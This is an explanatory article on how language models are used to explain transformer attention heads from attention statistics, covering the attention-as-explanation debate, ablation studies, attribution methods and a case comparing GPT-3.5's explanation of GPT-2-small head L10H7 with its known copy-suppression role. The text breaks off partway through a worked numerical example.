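# What language models can and cannot tell us when they explain transformer attention

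## What are attention statistics, and how is a language model asked to explain them?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its attention heads carry information from one token to another. For every text, each head produces a table of numbers showing how much each token draws on the others. Attention statistics are summaries of these tables, such as averages, rankings and measures of spread. In recent years, researchers have given these summaries to a second language model and asked it what the head does.

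An answer such as "this head links verbs to their subjects" can mean that the head attends from verbs to their subjects, that it processes the information from those subjects in a particular way, or that the model's output depends on the head. These are separate claims, and the tables are direct evidence only for the first.

### From tokens to an attention matrix

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer first splits its text into tokens, sometimes in places a reader would not expect. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that "Ralph" can be a single token when it follows a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph.

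Each token then gets a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the original model), and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel, followed by a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. Only the heads move information between tokens. GPT-2-small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use often, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

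Each layer reads the tokens' vectors, computes something from them and adds the result to them instead of overwriting them. At any depth, a token's vector is therefore the sum of its starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, where information written by one layer can be read by a later one and stays until some layer deletes it. They also show that the heads in a layer add to the sum independently of one another, which is why it makes sense to ask about a single head.

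Inside a head, learned matrices turn each token's running sum into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The head takes the dot product of one token's query with another token's key, and the larger the result, the more the first token "attends" to the second. The value is the content that then moves. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the computation is:

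A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

output = AV

Here d is the number of entries in each query or key vector, 64 in the original model. Dot products tend to grow with d, and Vaswani and colleagues divided by √d because they suspected that very large scores would leave the softmax with almost no gradient to learn from. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the row's total, which makes every weight positive and every row sum to 1.

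The attention matrix, A, has one row and one column per token. Row 4, for example, holds the fourth token's weights on the tokens it can attend to. In models that generate text, a mask sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, so every weight above the diagonal is zero. BERT, a 2018 Google model that appears in much of the older work on attention, has no such mask, so its tokens attend in both directions.

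### The QK circuit and the OV circuit

Before a head adds its result to the running sum, it multiplies AV by a fourth learned matrix, the output matrix. Elhage and colleagues observed that the four matrices work in pairs, which they named the QK and OV circuits. The query and key matrices form the QK circuit, which produces A and so determines where the head attends. The value and output matrices form the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes once it attends somewhere.

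"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" uses a thought experiment to show that where a head attends is separate from what it writes. The model is run once to record every attention matrix, then run again with those matrices frozen in place. In the second run, the QK circuits have no effect, but everything the heads write still depends on their OV circuits. So two heads could have identical attention matrices and opposite effects, with one making the attended token more likely to come next and the other making it less likely.

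The split even causes mistakes in very small models. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with a single layer of attention, in which one head may help with both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV circuit makes "mind" and "bay" more likely when a token attends to "keep". But the OV circuit does not take the attending token as input, so the head also promotes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". The attention matrix for such a text would show a weight from "in" to "keep", but it would not show that the head promotes "mind" and "bay".

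The best-known type of head is the induction head, whose definition has one part for each circuit. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a head that attends to tokens that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and whose output raises the probability of the token it attends to (copying). In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head at the second "cat" attends to "sat", which followed the first "cat", and makes "sat" more likely as the next token. An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer that copies some information about each token into the position after it. The key at "sat" therefore contains information about "cat" that the query at the second "cat" can match.

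Someone who saw only this row of the matrix, with its strong weight from "cat" to "sat", could reasonably conclude that the head links nouns to their verbs. Olsson and colleagues rule out that kind of reading by defining induction heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, which have no grammar.

### One row by hand

Suppose each word of "Lily fed the cat" is one token, and an attention head assigns weights of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 from the fourth token to the four tokens in order. The third column shows each weight as a multiple of 0.25, the average weight in a row of four. The last column shows each token's contribution to the row's entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which measures how widely the attention spreads.

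| Attended token | Weight p | Multiple of row average | −p log₂ p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lily | 0.60 | 2.4 | 0.44 |
| fed | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| the | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| cat | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| Whole row | 1.00 | | 1.49 |

The entropy is about 1.49 bits. Four equal weights would give 2 bits, the maximum for a row of four, and a single weight of 1 would give zero. At 1.49 bits, the attention is as spread out as if it fell evenly on 2.8 tokens.

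Expressing attention weights as multiples of their row's average makes rows of different lengths easier to compare, since a weight of 0.25 is average in a row of four tokens and very large in a row of a thousand. However, the largest possible multiple equals the number of tokens in the row, so ranking by multiple favours tokens late in a text, which have longer rows.

### Token-level and sequence-level statistics

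Researchers build two sorts of summary from rows like this one. Token-level statistics list actual tokens, either those a head attends to most or the strongest pairs of query token (whose row it is) and key token (which receives the weight). In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) kept the top 2.5% of a head's weights and listed them as pairs. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a browsing tool of the same name that ranks a head's query tokens and key tokens by average attention. Place names dominate both lists for one head in the middle layers of Claude Haiku 3.5.

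Lists like these are easy to read but omit a lot of information. Two separate rankings don't show which position attended to which. A list of pairs shows this but leaves out the weaker weights and usually the sentence around each pair, so a reader cannot tell whether "cat" attended to "sat" because of grammar, distance or repetition.

Sequence-level statistics drop the tokens and describe a head's behaviour over whole texts in a single number.

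| Statistic | How to compute it | What it throws away |
|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy | Average the entropy of all rows | Which tokens receive the weight, and how much rows differ |
| Share on the first token | Average the first column of the matrix | Where the rest of the weight goes |
| Mean distance | Average how far back the weight falls, counted in tokens | Whether the head always attends five tokens back, or half the time to the current token and half the time ten back |
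| Induction score | Average the weight on pairs that an exact repetition would predict | All behaviour that is not literal repetition |

A single statistic can stay the same even when a head attends mainly to a different word. In the worked row, the share on the first token is 0.60, and the mean distance is 0.60 × 3 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.10 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 2.4 tokens. If we swap the weights of "Lily" and "the", the head attends mainly to the neighbouring word instead of the start of the sentence. The share on the first token falls to 0.10 and the mean distance to 1.4 tokens, but the entropy is still 1.49 bits.

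Averaging entropy over rows also hides differences between them. A head whose rows all have an entropy of 1 bit has the same mean as a head with half its rows at 0 bits and half at 2. In a causally masked model, the first token can attend only to itself, so its row always has zero entropy, and the maximum possible entropy rises with each later row. Mean entropies from short and long texts are therefore not comparable without a correction. A high share of attention on the first token should also be interpreted cautiously, because that token is often an attention sink, which collects weight but contributes little content.

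The induction score is the most specific of the four because it is based on a hypothesis about what the head does. Luger and colleagues compute it on ordinary text to find induction heads quickly. They also found heads that do a looser version of what induction heads do, matching a word to its translation or antonym. The score does not track these heads because it compares only tokens.

All of these numbers, token-level and sequence-level alike, come from A. The OV circuit has left no mark on any of them.

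### From statistics to an explanation

Researchers use a language model to explain attention statistics because there are so many attention weights. A text of 1,000 tokens gives each head of a masked model about 500,000 weights. Llama-3B, a fairly small model by current standards, has 672 heads, so that text produces more than 300 million weights. GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers and would have over 2,300 heads even with Llama-3B's 24 heads per layer.

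OpenAI gave the same reason in 2023 for automating the study of neurons, the individual units of the feed-forward networks. Researchers had inspected them by hand, which does not scale to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote and scored explanations for all 307,200 neurons of a GPT-2 model. OpenAI reported that the vast majority scored poorly, but other researchers adopted the procedure, and work on attention heads uses the same three roles. The subject model is the transformer under study. The explainer is the language model that writes the explanation. The scorer is a model that is given only the explanation and uses it to predict what the component will do.

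This scheme is harder to apply to attention heads than to neurons. A neuron produces one number per token, so an experimenter can give the explainer a text with the activation printed beside each token. For each token, a head produces a whole row of attention weights. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies this as a central difficulty, because existing tools are designed for sparse, one-dimensional features and attention patterns are two-dimensional. The experimenter therefore has to flatten the matrix before an explainer can read it, and the choice of statistics determines how it is flattened.

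Hayes and colleagues ran simple children's stories through four subject models and recorded the attention matrices. They then reduced each head's matrices to a prompt of about 4,000 tokens that lists weighted token pairs, grouped from strong to weak. In a sample prompt for a head in the first layer of GPT-2-small, "He" attends to "He" with weight 1.000 and "smile" to "smile" with 0.993, while "said" attends to "me" with only 0.014. A reader can easily see from these pairs that the head mostly attends from each token to itself. Other heads are harder to interpret, and the prompt suggests looking for positional patterns, syntactic patterns, or a mixture, all of which concern where the head attends.

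Hayes and colleagues then asked the explainer for a Python function that would reproduce the matrix from the text alone. Most other projects ask for a sentence. OpenAI wrote an attention-head explainer whose answers follow the pattern "attends to X from Y", and Neuronpedia's *oai_attention-head*, a page on a public site for browsing the insides of models, shows what comes out: one answer reads "attends to the token "iPhone" from the token "Android"". (The examples on that page describe learned features, directions in a model's activations that stand for something recognisable, and not heads.)

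The last step is to check the answer on new text, because a description may fit only the examples in the prompt. If the explanation is a program, this requires no scorer. Hayes and colleagues ran their programs on held-out stories and compared the predicted matrices with the real ones. To test explanations in words, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, gave GPT-4 only the explanation of a head and asked whether the head would be active on each of a set of new prompts. Both tests use the subject model's recorded behaviour as the ground truth, which does not depend on what the explainer wrote.

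Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. Hayes and colleagues produced programs for all 1,664 heads of their four models for roughly $150 in fees, about nine cents a head.

### Plausible, faithful, and the use of ablation

Easily generated explanations are useful only if they are correct, and an explanation can sound correct when it is wrong. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to people and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process, and warns that conflating the two is dangerous. People are especially likely to conflate them when a language model writes the explanation. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of the field, concludes that such explanations are more plausible than those from other methods but are not guaranteed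 to be faithful.

*LLMs Explain't* (2026) gives the example of wrongly concluding that a head must capture the relation between a thing and its category because it attends from "Labradoodle" to "dog". If the evidence comes from sentences like "Our dog is a Labradoodle", and each word is one token, a head that always attends three tokens back would produce the same weight. For that head, the category explanation is plausible but unfaithful, and the faithful explanation is about position. A different sentence can distinguish the two kinds of head. In "The dog that my neighbour bought is a Labradoodle", a category head should still attend to "dog", but the positional head will attend to "bought".

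This test works because the disagreement is about which tokens the head attends to, and the attention matrix shows that. Faithfulness in the wider sense is harder to establish. A model's decision process cannot be observed directly, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, so researchers use indirect measures that rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

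To test whether a model's output depends on a head, researchers usually use ablation. They remove or neutralise the head, run the model again and see what changes. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe two common forms. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a dataset, which lowers the risk of pushing the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. Neither form tests whether a written explanation of the head is correct, since a head can matter a great deal even if the explanation is wrong about why.

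*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which models predicted artificial token sequences whose regularities they could learn only from the text in front of them. When the experimenters set the outputs of all induction heads to zero, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance accuracy, and a model with 3 billion parameters did far worse than before but stayed above chance. To check whether losing that many heads of any kind would cause the same drop, the experimenters instead zeroed an equal number of randomly chosen heads of other kinds, and accuracy barely changed.

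## Does attention show what a model's output depends on?

Ablating a head takes extra runs of the model, whereas every run already produces attention weights. Researchers long used the weights as a shortcut, assuming that a model's output depended on the words it attended to strongly. Any claim about influence from an explainer given only attention statistics relies on the same assumption, and if that assumption is wrong, using a more capable explainer will not help.

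Three papers tested whether attention shows what a model's output depends on in 2019, mostly using recurrent networks, which were still common then. A recurrent network reads a text word by word and produces a vector for each word that also reflects the words around it. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a classifier turns the average into a prediction. This setup was a favourable test for attention because the weights fed almost directly into the output, whereas in a transformer hundreds of heads and many feed-forward networks lie in between.

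### Different attention, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention explains predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and replacing the weights with very different ones should change the prediction. They tested both on networks trained to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another.

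"Attention is not Explanation" ranks the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient (how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in the word's input) and by leave-one-out (how much the output changes when the word is deleted). Agreement between rankings is given as Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On IMDB film reviews, attention had a τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, its τ with gradients was only about 0.1. Leave-one-out agreed better with gradients than with attention on every dataset but one.

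Jain and Wallace then replaced the attention weights in each trained network and kept the rest of the network fixed. They first shuffled the weights at random. They then used an optimiser to search for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the network attended strongly to "waste" and gave a score of 0.01, meaning the review was almost certainly negative. The score was still 0.01 with alternative weights that emphasised "was". Randomly shuffling the weights moved the score by a median of 0.006.

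In some cases, such as when a network predicted diabetes from a patient's hospital records, changing its attention did change the prediction. Jain and Wallace suspected that these diabetes predictions depended on a few highly indicative words.

They also suggested a likely cause for the general failure. By the time the vector at "was" reaches the attention layer, it may contain information from the whole review, including "waste". When they used a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the τ between attention and gradients on IMDB rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. The same problem is likely to affect transformers, because every layer mixes information between positions.

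### Removing what the model attends to most

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that attention weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by their importance to the model's output. They did not examine how those vectors relate to the original words. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed.

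One of Serrano and Smith's networks sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and assigned attention weights to whole sentences. Removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the predicted topic in 9.2% of cases, compared with 1.8% for a randomly chosen sentence, so the weights gave some information about which sentences influenced the prediction. But in 89.6% of cases neither removal changed the topic, even though the texts had only about six sentences on average. They suggest that a question about sport may contain several sentences that are each enough to identify the topic.

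Serrano and Smith also removed items one at a time until the prediction changed. If attention ranks importance well, removing the items with the highest weights first should change the prediction quickly. This usually took fewer removals than a random order, but ranking items by gradient often took fewer still. In ten of the 16 models whose encoders mixed information between words, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order on more than half of the texts. In models without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which fits Jain and Wallace's result with the simpler encoder. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance.

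### What counts as an explanation?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the weak correlations with gradients and leave-one-out convincing, but objected to the conclusion that Jain and Wallace drew from replacing the attention weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected partly because an optimiser had picked the alternative weights separately for each text, and no network had learned to produce them. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, and a two-way classifier reduces them all to one number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result. They also argued that attention offers *an* explanation and does not have to be *the* explanation, so finding a second set of weights that works does not discredit the first.

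They proposed several tests, scored with F1, a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. One test forced the network to attend equally to everything. On AG News articles, F1 barely changed, falling from 0.964 to 0.960. If a network doesn't need its attention layer, altering the weights cannot reveal much about whether attention explains anything, so they dropped the two news datasets. The diabetes records were a better test case because F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

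They also retrained the same network from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. For patients without diabetes, the weights differed a good deal between runs. The very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for such cases are therefore less striking than they first appear.

Another test used the attention weights from a trained recurrent network in a much simpler network that processes each word without its context. If the weights are higher for informative words, they should help the simpler network too. On the diabetes records, the simpler network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the recurrent network's weights.

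Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete networks to make the same predictions as the originals while attending differently. They succeeded, although the new weights were less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had found. With these weights, the simple network scored an F1 of 0.700 on IMDB, compared with 0.863 with equal weights. On a dataset of anaemia patients, however, the alternative weights worked as well as the originals (0.932 against 0.931). *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) later tried the same training on question answering and sentence inference, where it failed to produce different attention. Alternative weights may therefore be easy to find partly because the earlier tasks were simple classification.

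The two sides were largely answering different questions. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that trained attention weights tend to mark informative words, which is a reasonable sense of "explanation". But this doesn't establish that a particular prediction depended on the words with the largest weights. On that narrower question, the results from Serrano and Smith and the correlations from Jain and Wallace remain valid.

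### Why a large weight can contribute little

A token's attention weight can differ from its influence partly because the weight multiplies a vector that the OV circuit produces from that token. A large weight on a very short vector adds almost nothing. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring each token's contribution as its weight times the length of its vector, or α‖f(x)‖.

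The row from "Lily fed the cat" shows how much difference this can make. The weights below are the same as before, and the vector lengths are invented.

| Attended token | Weight | Vector length | Weight × length | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lily | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 12% |
| fed | 0.25 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 60% |
| the | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 16% |
| cat | 0.05 | 1.20 | 0.06 | 12% |

"Lily" receives 60% of the attention but accounts for only 12% of the total contribution, while "fed" receives 25% of the attention and accounts for 60% of the contribution. The contributions suggest that the head mostly passes on information from the verb, but an explainer given only the weights would probably describe it as looking up the subject of the sentence.

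Real vectors usually differ less in length than these. Kobayashi and colleagues found that lengths in BERT typically range from 0.78 to 1.22 times the average, so for most tokens the weight is a fair guide to the size of the contribution. The exceptions were full stops, commas and the special markers BERT adds at the start of a text and between its segments, which received very large weights but generally contributed little. For the separator marker, weight and length had a correlation of −0.69, so its vectors tended to be shorter where the attention was stronger. According to *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025), the same mismatch affects frequent words in general.

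These markers are attention sinks, as the first token (here "Lily") often is in models that generate text. A common explanation is that each row must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve still has to put its weight somewhere, and putting it on a token with a very short vector has little effect on the head's output.

Multiplying each attention weight by the length of its vector corrects for sinks but ignores the vector's direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel out, even though each appears to contribute a lot. Different weights can also produce the same output. Suppose three tokens have the one-entry value vectors 1, 2 and 3. Attending half to the first and half to the third gives 2, and so does attending only to the second. Value vectors in the original transformer have 64 entries, so once a text is slightly longer than 64 tokens, the weights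 can always be changed without changing the head's output.

*Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021) removes the part of the attention matrix that cancels out in this way. This changes the weights on BERT's separator marker and punctuation, and gives more weight to linguistic features. But two sensible corrections can give different results for the same token. This one hardly changes the weight on the opening marker, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues found that this marker also contributes little.

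### Does a position in a deep layer still stand for its word?

People usually label the rows and columns of an attention matrix with the words of the input. *LLMs Explain't* questions whether those labels still apply in deeper layers. The researchers had hoped to use attention to learn how models represent categories. They traced the vectors through the layers and found that each one quickly became a mixture of information from several positions. By the middle layers, the vectors were substantially less similar to the tokens' initial vectors.

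They then shuffled the token vectors, added noise to the attention scores and swapped positions, but the attention maps still looked linguistically structured. If a map looks meaningful even when its input is nonsense, its appearance is poor evidence that the head handles a linguistic relation. An explainer could easily write a convincing account of such a map.

These results are less decisive than they seem. *LLMs Explain't* gives no figures for its attention experiments and no comparison of how structured the altered and original maps were. A drop in similarity also doesn't mean that the original word is gone. If later layers add a perpendicular vector of length 3 to a starting vector of length 1, the similarity (the cosine of the angle between the old and new vectors) falls from 1 to 0.32, even though the new vector still contains all of the old one.

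Earlier layers mix information between positions, and induction heads depend on this mixing to find the token they attend to. A high weight on a position shows that the head reads from there, but the useful information at that position may have come from another word, sometimes an unrelated one.

### Learning which heads to trust

Attention can still predict influence well if researchers first find out which heads are informative. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) examines which parts of a text a model relies on when it writes an answer. Researchers can measure this directly by removing parts of the text, running the model again and seeing how much less likely the same answer becomes, but they have to repeat the process for every new answer.

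Their method, AT2, learns from such removals once and then relies on attention alone. It gives each head h a coefficient θ and scores each part of the text, s, as follows:

score(s) = Σ θₕ × (attention from the answer to s in head h)

Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned the coefficients from 2,000 examples. They removed random parts of each text 32 times, which took about 64,000 runs of the model. Once the coefficients are learned, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run.

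One of their examples shows why heads need separate coefficients. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, was given a report on an American football game and answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to 27, 21 and 25, the distances of his three field goals. Heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to seemingly unrelated parts of the report. Averaging over all heads would mix the useful signal with the rest.

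Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Phi-3.5-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. They measured how well the scores predicted the effect of new random removals, and how much less likely the answer became without the five highest-scoring parts. AT2 consistently beat gradients and a plain average over all heads. The plain average did quite badly on Phi-3.5-mini. AT2 did about as well as methods that need at least 32 removals for every new answer.

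The coefficients also worked on kinds of task that were not in the training data, but they followed no common pattern across models. In Phi-3.5-mini the influential heads were concentrated in the middle layers, while in the other two models they were spread more evenly. There is no obvious rule for which heads to trust, so each model has to be calibrated separately.

### Same weights, different summaries

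*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) scores input tokens using MACS, a fixed rule with no learned coefficients. For each layer, MACS takes the largest attention weight that any head gives to a token. It then multiplies these values across all layers, with a minimum value so that one layer of low attention does not bring the score close to zero. A token scores highly only if some head attends to it strongly in nearly every layer.

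They compared MACS with three other methods and with random scores on 350 reading-comprehension questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B. Like MACS, Attention Rollout uses only attention weights, but it multiplies whole attention matrices across layers. AtMan changes the attention scores and measures the effect on the output, and AttnLRP traces the output backwards through the network.

The table gives two results for each method. The first is how well the method ranks the words of the correct answer above the rest of the passage. For the second, Lan and colleagues masked tokens so that the model could no longer attend to them, starting with the lowest-scoring tokens in one run and the highest-scoring in another, and compared how much of the original output remained. Higher is better in both columns.

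| Method | Finding the answer | Masking test |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.113 | −0.006 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 |
| AtMan | 0.315 | 0.055 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.323 |
| MACS | 0.601 | 0.315 |

How attention weights are summarised matters a great deal. Rollout and MACS start from the same weights, but MACS does almost four times as well on the masking test and roughly matches the more complex AttnLRP.

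The table also shows that finding the right answer in a passage differs from finding what the output depends on. AtMan is twice as good as Rollout at finding the answer but slightly worse on the masking test, which is the relevant test for claims about influence. The answer-finding scores are also somewhat inflated, because Lan and colleagues counted only the moment during each response when a method ranked the answer best, and nobody could pick that moment without already knowing the answer.

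### Predicting mistakes from attention patterns

*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* used attention to predict whether a model's output would be correct. The researchers treated attention matrices as images and trained a vision model, AP-MAE, to fill in hidden patches. They first put the weights on a logarithmic scale because a few tokens with very high attention would otherwise have dominated the training. They then grouped similar patterns for each head and trained a classifier to predict from these groups whether StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, had completed a piece of Java code correctly.

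Half of the completions were correct, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The classifier reached 55% to 60% on tasks such as filling in a variable name and just over 70% on predicting the end of a line. The patterns therefore contain some information about correctness, but not much on most tasks. A harder baseline than chance would be the probability that StarCoder2 assigns to its own completion.

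The researchers then ablated the heads that had most influenced the classifier, testing the models on 1,000 completions that had been correct and 1,000 that had been wrong. In the best case, ablating a few heads in the largest model raised the number of correct completions from 1,000 to 1,271. Removing too many severely damaged performance. In the smallest model, which has 720 heads, completions of text strings collapsed after the researchers removed 100 to 200 of these heads, whereas removing heads at random caused a gradual decline.

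Ablating heads whose patterns had pointed to mistakes improved the model's performance, but so did ablating a few of the heads whose patterns had pointed most strongly to *correct* completions. The researchers suspect that several circuits compete inside the model and that removing one can help another, though they say this needs more research. The patterns identified heads that mattered, but only the ablations showed whether those heads helped or did harm.

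### What an explainer can say about influence

An explainer given raw attention weights can report that a head attends from an answer to the numbers in a passage. To claim that the answer depends on those numbers, it needs evidence from interventions, such as the measured effect of removing the numbers or a score that has already predicted such effects well in the same model. AT2 has this support because it learned from removals, and MACS has it because Lan and colleagues tested it by masking. A plain average over heads has no such support until someone tests it, and it did badly on Phi-3.5-mini.

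Interventions can mislead too. Kadem and Zheng point out that if two components perform the same function, removing either one may change little, while removing both changes a lot. The same problem arises with Serrano and Smith's questions about sport if several sentences reveal the topic. So an explainer should not conclude that a head does nothing just because ablating it changes nothing, since another head may have taken over its function.

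## What does a language model say when shown one head's statistics?

A head whose function researchers have already worked out is a good test for an explainer. Connor Henderson's demonstration of AttentionData, a tool he wrote at a hackathon, allows such a test. He gave GPT-3.5 statistics on head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2-small (both counted from zero), usually written L10H7. His notebook links to a paper that had studied this head closely, so readers can compare GPT-3.5's explanation with the paper's.

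### The answer from GPT-3.5

AttentionData runs a model on a set of texts, records a head's attention matrices and turns them into a prompt for an OpenAI model. It expresses each weight as a multiple of its row's average. Henderson used 100 web documents, and the tool drew 20 samples from them for L10H7. He sent the resulting prompt to a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

GPT-3.5 answered that the head attends to the names of people and organisations, to verbs and other words for actions or events, and to the beginnings and ends of sentences. It concluded that the head favours "information-carrying tokens" and that this helps the transformer produce coherent text.

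The notebook prints this answer but not the prompt, so readers can't check the answer against the exact input GPT-3.5 received. It also prints two other lists for the same head. One gives the ten tokens with the highest multiples, which are "in", "measure", "by", "now", "their", "children", "B", "on", "week" and "3". None of these is clearly a name, and only "measure" could be a verb. The other is a random draw of 15 above-average weights, which includes "Gold", "Dept" and "Wednesday" (twice) alongside "than", "of" and "really", but no verbs.

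The top ten tokens also tie at exactly 29.0 times the average. A multiple cannot exceed the number of tokens in the row, so the length of the samples probably capped all ten at the same value. If so, their order is arbitrary, and many other tokens may have tied with them.

### What the head does

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that L10H7 mainly stops GPT-2-small from repeating words it has just read. In their example, "All's fair in love and war", the model's earlier layers predict "love" after "and" because "love" has just appeared. L10H7 picks up this prediction from the running sum at "and", attends back to the earlier "love", and lowers the score of "love" as the next word, which makes "war" more likely. In a blog post about the work, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report that without L10H7 the model completes the phrase as "love and love".

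McDougall and colleagues support this account with evidence from both of the head's circuits. To study the OV circuit, they calculated what the head would write if it attended to each token in the model's vocabulary. For 84.70% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten that the head suppressed most. On real text, the figure was 78.24% for token pairs with an attention weight above 10%.

One test of L10H7's QK circuit used a query that contained only the prediction of a single token and measured which key matched it best. In 95.72% of cases, the best match was the predicted token itself. The match was much weaker when the query instead contained the model's representation of that token as an input. L10H7 therefore compares the model's predictions with the tokens already in the text, rather than just linking repeated words.

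They then measured how much of the head's effect copy suppression explains. They removed everything that L10H7 does except copy suppression, and compared the result with removing the head's whole direct effect:

effect explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(whole effect removed)

D is the average KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions move from the original ones. By this measure, copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of the effect. If removing the whole effect moves the predictions by 1 unit, keeping only copy suppression moves them by 0.231 units.

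This percentage depends on the measure. McDougall and colleagues got 82% when they used the average change in the model's prediction error, but 45% when they counted the size of every change regardless of direction. The procedure also gave more than 50% for many other late heads, although L10H7 scored highest.

In a stricter test, the head's attention could depend only on the predictions. This recovered 25% of the effect, or 61% after adjustments. The head's attention clearly also depends on other information, and McDougall and colleagues don't know what it is.

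### Comparing the two accounts

| GPT-3.5's claim | What the research found | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Attends to names | Attends to earlier tokens that the model is about to repeat, which are often names | Partly right |
| Attends to action words | Nothing in the mechanism favours verbs | Unsupported |
| Attends to the edges of sentences | Nothing in the mechanism concerns sentence boundaries | Unsupported |
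| Favours words that carry information | Suppresses function words such as "their" and "in" the least | Partly right, but about the effect |
| Helps to produce coherent text | Improves predictions on average | True of most heads |
| No claim | Lowers the probability of the attended token | Missing |

The claim about names has some support. In the stricter test, the model's predictions changed markedly in 57 of 6,000 cases, and in 39 of those L10H7 had attended most to a capitalised word. Capitalised words are far less common in ordinary text, but these 57 cases were unusual and don't show how often the head attends to names overall. A model is likely to predict a name again once a text has mentioned it, so a head that attends to earlier words predicted to repeat will often attend to names.

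Human researchers had made a similar mistake. Earlier work tested GPT-2-small on sentences about people and found what became known as "negative name mover heads", which pushed against the correct name. McDougall and colleagues showed that L10H7 treats names the same way as other words. The word to repeat just happened to be a name in the earlier test sentences.

The claim about informative words is harder to judge. L10H7's main mechanism, suppression, is weakest on function words, so the head's effect does fall mainly on words with more content. But "in" and "their", two of the words it suppresses least, are among the ten tokens with the highest attention multiples in Henderson's notebook.

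GPT-3.5's remark about coherent text would fit almost any head in a working language model. It also hides the surprising fact that L10H7 makes the model's predictions worse on almost as many tokens as it makes them better. Most heads in the last few layers show the same pattern.

Most importantly, GPT-3.5's answer omits that L10H7 suppresses names, making the model less likely to say them. Someone who read the answer would probably assume that the head passes on information about names so that the model can use them.

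### Reversing the sign

GPT-3.5 could not have found the suppression in the attention weights, however carefully it read them. For the token in row i, the head writes

output(i) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ × OV(xⱼ)

where Aᵢⱼ is the weight on token j, xⱼ is the vector at token j when it reaches the head, and OV(xⱼ) is what the OV circuit makes of that vector. Now suppose that an experimenter reverses the sign of everything the OV circuit produces. The vectors xⱼ stay the same because they come from earlier layers. A stays the same too, because the head computes it from queries and keys alone. Every statistic of this head on this text is identical to the last decimal, but the head now writes the exact opposite of what it wrote before. A head that suppressed the tokens it attended to would copy them instead.

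As an example with invented numbers, suppose that "love" and "war" are the only candidates for the next word, with scores of 5 and 4 before L10H7 acts. The head attends to "love" with a weight of 0.60, and its OV circuit lowers the score of "love" by 3 per unit of weight.

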